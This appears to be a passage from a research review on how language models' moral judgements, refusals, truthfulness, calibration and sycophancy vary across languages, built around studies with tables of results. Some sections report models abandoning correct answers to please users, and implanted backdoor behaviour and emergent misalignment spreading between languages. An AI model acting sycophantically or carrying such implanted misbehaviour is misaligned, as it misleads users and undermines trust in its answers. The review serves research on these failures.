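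Models have no childhood memories, but they do learn norms mainly in one language, since most of their training examples of refusing and of following stated values are in English. If the findings on people extend to models, norms learned in English should weigh less on judgements made in another language. The human evidence supports only a weak version of this norm-access prediction, in which the change is small and sometimes absent.

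Such a change should matter mostly in close calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule against an act has a weight of 10 in English and 8 in Swahili. Reasons for breaking the rule that have a weight of 2 would be too weak in both languages, but reasons with a weight of 9 would outweigh the rule in Swahili. A model should therefore refuse a plain request for help with poisoning a neighbour in either language, but its answer could differ between languages if a user asks to read a partner's messages because the partner might be planning to hurt someone.

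The findings on Venetian also suggest a way to tell the norm-access prediction apart from the exposure prediction, under which protection depends on how well a model knows a language. Venetian speakers knew their language well but had seldom used it in school or public life. Similarly, a model might be fluent in a language but have had no safety training in it. Its norms should hold in that language if the exposure prediction is right, but weaken slightly if the norm-access prediction is right.

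The ideal test would compare two languages that a model knows equally well, only one of which was in its safety training. Llama's refusal rates are inconclusive. They were better in Thai, which its tuning included, than in Japanese or Korean, but better still in Arabic, which the tuning left out.

A model also learns norms from ordinary text in each language, so if English norms influence its answers less, Japanese norms may have taken their place. A test that only counts departures from the English answers would record this as a failure.

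Experiments on people don't support a prediction about honesty in either direction. Weaker access to norms should make people lie more in a second language, but the clearest experiment found that they lied less. The best explanation for that result is mental effort, which probably doesn't apply to models.

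## Whether models keep their values and honesty across languages

Refusals are fairly easy to score because almost everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help with a poisoning, but many questions about values have no agreed answer. If a model judges a family quarrel differently in Hindi and in English, a norm it learned in English may not have carried over to Hindi, or it may be giving the answer that more Hindi speakers would give. Honesty has a clearer standard, but a model can give a false answer either because it doesn't know the truth or because it doesn't state what it represents as true.

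### The same dilemmas in many languages

*Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) tested whether models show anything like the foreign-language effect in people, and found that the models' biases in moral dilemmas differed between languages. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) found similar differences in five models, using 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages.

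Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, went much further, with 19 models and 107 languages. They used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In each language, they recorded how often a model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and people of high status over people of low status. These six shares form a vector p, and a model's misalignment is its distance from the human vector:

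misalignment = ‖p(human) − p(model)‖

The score is 0 if all six shares match and about 2.45 if they are as far apart as possible.

Every model's choices varied between languages. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model, sometimes spared pets over people in languages such as Georgian and Filipino, but never in English, German or Hungarian. For most models, misalignment barely correlated with a language's number of speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, compared with 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.57 in Maltese.

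Jin and colleagues conclude that models are about as well aligned in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This conclusion is too strong, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text, as the comparison of Yoruba with Belarusian showed. The misalignment score can also make a model look well aligned in a language it barely understands, such as Luxembourgish, because random guesses can score better than consistent choices. If people spare the young in 70% of cases, a model that always spares the young is 30 points off, while one that picks at random is only 20 points off. GPT-4o mini had the worst score mainly because its choices were so one-sided.

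Some of the variation probably comes from wording. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each dilemma, at least four of the five answers agreed in only 75.9% of cases.

Other studies disagree about whether models' answers shift more in languages with less text. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured models' political positions in 14 languages and found that Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian could shift them about as much as French or German. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found that a model's answers to cultural questions became less consistent as the researchers added languages with less web text. That study compared only eight languages, which also differed in script, region and translation quality. The exposure prediction fits refusals considerably better than it fits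 moral choices.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) found that newer models still judge values more accurately in some languages than in others. The gap between the best and worst languages was 26 points for GPT-5.2 and less than 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a rubric instead of bare definitions reduced its gap from 16.3 points to 10.6. This fits the norm-access prediction, since a model doesn't have to recall a standard that the prompt spells out. But the rubric could also have helped by making the task clearer.

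### Lost norms and local ones

A user in Seoul who asks whether to move an ageing parent into a care home may well want an answer that takes Korean expectations seriously. *MET* (2026) argues that models should reason within the user's culture, especially in fields such as law and healthcare, and that translating American dilemmas directly into Korean or Hindi removes the cultural context. This argument does not justify giving more help with poisoning someone when the request is in Korean. Differences between cultures in a model's answers are welcome where reasonable people disagree, but much less so where a norm protects someone from serious harm.

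Comparing a model's answers with those of people who speak the language is one way to tell whether the model is following a local norm or has lost a norm it holds in other languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 open models in *One Model, Many Morals*, using moral judgements collected separately from speakers of six languages. They scored agreement using weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

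| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speakers' own judgements | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If the models had adopted local norms, agreement should have been high in every language. The Hindi score looks too low to be explained by a difference in values. A model that gave the same verdict every time would score 0.33 if the two verdicts were equally common. The models may have misunderstood the Hindi dilemmas or failed to give usable verdicts, but Farid and colleagues don't establish which.

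A second model labelled the kind of reasoning in Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations of its verdicts. The most common label was reasoning from consequences in every language except Hindi, where it was reasoning from duty. The Hindi exception fits earlier research on South Asian values, but most of the expected cultural differences didn't appear. For example, Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on social harmony.

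A model asked directly for its opinion may give an answer it would never give in ordinary use. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models to imagine surveying ten people about a topic and compared the invented answers with the World Values Survey. The prompts were in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and named no country. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion better, but OpenAI's models showed no such benefit outside English. The models' answers also varied more than repeated samples of real people's answers, so some apparent differences in values may be noise.

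*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarises earlier survey studies in which naming a country, or using its language, moved models' answers only partway towards that country's values. Models answering on behalf of a group could also reproduce stereotypes about it.

The best evidence for local norms comes from *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which asked models for moral ratings in nine languages. In dilemmas that involved possible wrongdoing by an institution but left the outcome uncertain, models judged predatory officials and disloyal organisations more harshly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. People in Denmark and Japan generally perceive less corruption in their countries, so the models may have absorbed different expectations from text in each language. But the ratings would look the same if a norm against corruption came mainly from English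 training and had less effect in Hindi and Bengali. The analysis was exploratory and can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Thai fits the norm-access prediction a little better, because a weakened norm should matter most in ambiguous cases. Ratings in Thai were fairly permissive when the wrongdoing was ambiguous but much stricter when the text named it explicitly. However, no other language showed this reversal.

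### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

A model may judge a Chinese dilemma differently from its English translation because of how it reads the dilemma or how it reasons about it. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by also testing mismatched pairs, such as an English dilemma with written reasoning in Chinese. Nine models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong in 847 disputes from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas.

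On the Reddit disputes, changing the language a model reasoned in shifted the share of narrators it judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the dilemma. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were nearly the same. The shift varied widely between models. It was less than 3 points in either case for Claude Sonnet 4, but more than 20 for Baidu's Ernie when the language of its reasoning changed.

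The language of the dilemma also matters. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing it reversed more individual verdicts than changing the reasoning language did in seven of the nine models. Many of those reversals must have cancelled out, because some verdicts became harsher and others more lenient, while changing the reasoning language pushed verdicts more consistently in one direction.

Models were generally more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. Li and colleagues also estimated how much considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness affected each model's verdicts, and found that the ranking of these considerations stayed very similar across conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The models seem to have applied the same values less strictly in Chinese, which is close to the norm-access prediction.

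The parallel with bilinguals is incomplete, though. People become more willing to break a rule when they use a foreign language, whichever language that is. Four of the nine models came from Chinese companies, and if Chinese is one of their strongest languages, the parallel implies that they should not become more lenient in Chinese than in English. The average shift doesn't show whether they did. Reasoning in Chinese was also only about a quarter as long as in English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the differences without removing them.

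### Knowing a fact and stating it

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to an earthworm cut in half. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) had professionals translate it into four languages. They tested open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Six instruction-tuned models gave truthful answers to 76.5% of questions in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. The drop from English to Basque was 11 points for Gemma 2 27B and 30 for Llama 3.1 8B.

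The order follows the exposure prediction, but the scores don't show why an answer was false. For example, untuned models answered in Basque that a halved earthworm becomes two worms. They may never have learned that this is false, or they may have learned it in a form they couldn't use in Basque.

Evasive answers can also raise truthfulness scores, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Human raters judged the untuned Llama 3 70B truthful 36% of the time in English and 58% in Spanish, but 98% of its English answers were informative, compared with 67% of its Spanish ones. As with refusal tests, a model can score better in one language because its answers are less useful there.

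Looking inside a model can help show whether it doesn't know a fact or knows it but fails to state it. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that in 21.7% of the factual errors it examined, the model had apparently arrived at the right answer in English and then given a wrong one in the target language. The model could usually translate the answer when asked only to translate.

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in eight open models, using 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages. They compared each model's verdicts with those of a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

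| | English | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |

The models' own verdicts were about 0.046 worse outside English. The probe was also 0.026 worse, so the models represented the truth somewhat less clearly. The remaining 0.021 came from models making less use of the information they had (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Aziz and colleagues found a similar gap for refusals, where models often detected harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. Here, though, more than half of the loss came from models representing the truth less clearly.

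### Do languages share a direction for truth?

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) examined whether a model's internal activity has a direction that separates true statements from false ones, much as the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If languages shared such a direction, a model that learned to read it in English could also read it in Arabic.

In a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the model's verdicts on Arabic claims scored 0.523, hardly better than guessing, while a probe on its internal activity scored 0.871. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model separates true from false in Arabic along a different direction from the one it uses to produce a verdict.

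A simplified version of their example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model represents each claim by two numbers and uses only the first to judge whether the claim is true. In English, true claims are at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0), so the model is always right. In Arabic, true claims are at (5, 7) and false ones at (5, 3). These are as far apart as in English, but they have the same first number, so the model gives both the same verdict. Subtracting the Arabic average, (5, 5), and rotating the result 90 degrees clockwise puts the claims where they are in English.

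To make the same correction in real models, the researchers used 750 claims in English and each other language. After subtracting each language's average, they looked for the rotation R that best matched the other language's activity, A, to the English activity, B:

minimise ‖AR − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

R must keep all distances the same, so the correction can't add information about which claims are true. Applied at up to three layers, the correction raised the average score in languages other than English from 0.823 to 0.859, and the small Llama's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. When the researchers matched each claim with the wrong English claim, the scores fell well below those of the uncorrected models.

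These results support a weaker form of the shared-meaning prediction, in which claims are arranged in much the same way across languages but the model can't always use that arrangement. The study of bilinguals' brain cells found a similarly shared arrangement of meanings. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions in well-resourced languages were nearly parallel, so refusal may need less correction than truth.

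The rotation matters mainly in small models. Before any correction, the gap between English and the other languages was only 0.006 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.014 for Llama 3.3 70B. The rotation also doesn't fix every case. The 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.642 in Arabic without it and only 0.658 with it.

Even in one language, a direction that separates true from false statements may not represent truth in general. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain statements got negated ones backwards in some early layers, classifying true statements as false. Ahmad and colleagues made their false claims by replacing the right answer with a wrong one, as in "The capital of France is Rome", so a probe could do well by detecting that two names don't belong together. Testing the same directions on negated claims in every language would show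 whether what the models share across languages is closer to truth.

### Confidence and flattery

An honest model should also indicate when it might be wrong. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that calibration is worse in low-resource languages and in languages unlike English.

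Training in well-resourced languages can make this worse. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that such training raised models' confidence in low-resource languages while their accuracy barely improved. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of its answers, reduced the problem without any examples in low-resource languages.

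A model can also know the right answer but abandon it to please the user. Researchers call this sycophancy. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then objected to their answers in four ways, such as saying that most people disagreed. The objections never suggested a particular alternative. The table gives the percentage of initially correct TruthfulQA answers that each model changed.

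| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3 | 30.0 | 45.9 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 |

Counting only initially correct answers matters because in about 41% of all Llama's TruthfulQA trials, the model first answered incorrectly and then changed its answer. Those changes are little evidence of whether it would abandon a correct answer.

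Qwen gave way most in English, where it was also most accurate. If training had taught it, mostly in English, to stick to the truth, the norm-access prediction would be that it gave way least in English. But training on human preferences can also teach flattery, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. If Qwen learned flattery mostly from English examples, the same prediction would be that it flatters most in English. The prediction is therefore hard to test on finished models, because the expected result depends on which habit the training instilled.

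Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, found more sycophancy in languages with less data. They tested six models in 38 languages by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to a prewritten reply that endorsed the user's opinion or to one that disagreed or declined. The preference for agreement was between 11 points (Llama 3.1 8B) and 36 points (Sarvam-M) higher in five languages nearly absent from instruction training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-resourced languages. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 showed almost no increase in the languages between these two groups, which included several Indian languages their developers had targeted. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

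Qwen 2.5 7B gave way to objections most in English in the first study and agreed more in the least-resourced languages in the second. These results are compatible because the first study covered only well-resourced languages and the two measured different behaviour. A model has to understand an objection to change its answer in response, but it may prefer an agreeable reply simply because that reply is easier to predict. If the agreeable replies repeated more of the user's words, a model weak in Khmer could favour them for that reason alone. Shah and colleagues used prewritten replies to avoid garbled answers, but their method can't rule out this explanation.

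### Bad traits that spread between languages

If languages share the concepts behind a model's behaviour, undesirable traits should spread between languages as easily as desirable ones. Overconfidence evidently does, and broader character traits may too. *Personality Vector* (2025) took the changes that training on English dialogue had made to a model's personality and merged them into a Korean model and a Chinese one. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction, which would be hard to explain if the training had affected only English wording.

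Results for deliberately implanted misbehaviour are much less consistent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which such behaviour spread to other languages more than 90% of the time in GPT-4o but not at all in three other models. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025), the rate ranged from 13% to 72% across three models. More capable multilingual models may spread it more easily, which would fit the shared-meaning prediction. But implanted behaviour often depends on a particular cue in the prompt, so it is a poor stand-in for a model's general values.

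Emergent misalignment would make a better test. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on many unrelated questions. Researchers could give copies of one model the same narrow training in English, Japanese or Swahili, and test every copy in all three languages. If the bad behavior is tied to concepts the languages share, it should appear in all three. If norms have less influence outside the language of training, the behavior should be strongest in the language each copy was trained in.

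A similar experiment could test whether a norm weakens in another language because it transfers poorly or because that language has its own local version. Researchers could teach a model an invented norm that no society holds, such as that the younger of two neighbours must always apologise first. Ordinary text in any language would contain no competing version, so if the norm weakened in another language, it would have weakened in transfer. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models acquire most of their stances from example answers and that later preference training barely changes them, which suggests teaching the norm through example answers. One copy of the model could learn from examples in English and another from examples in Swahili. The tests could include comprehension checks in both languages and some dilemmas in which the norm only narrowly decides the answer.
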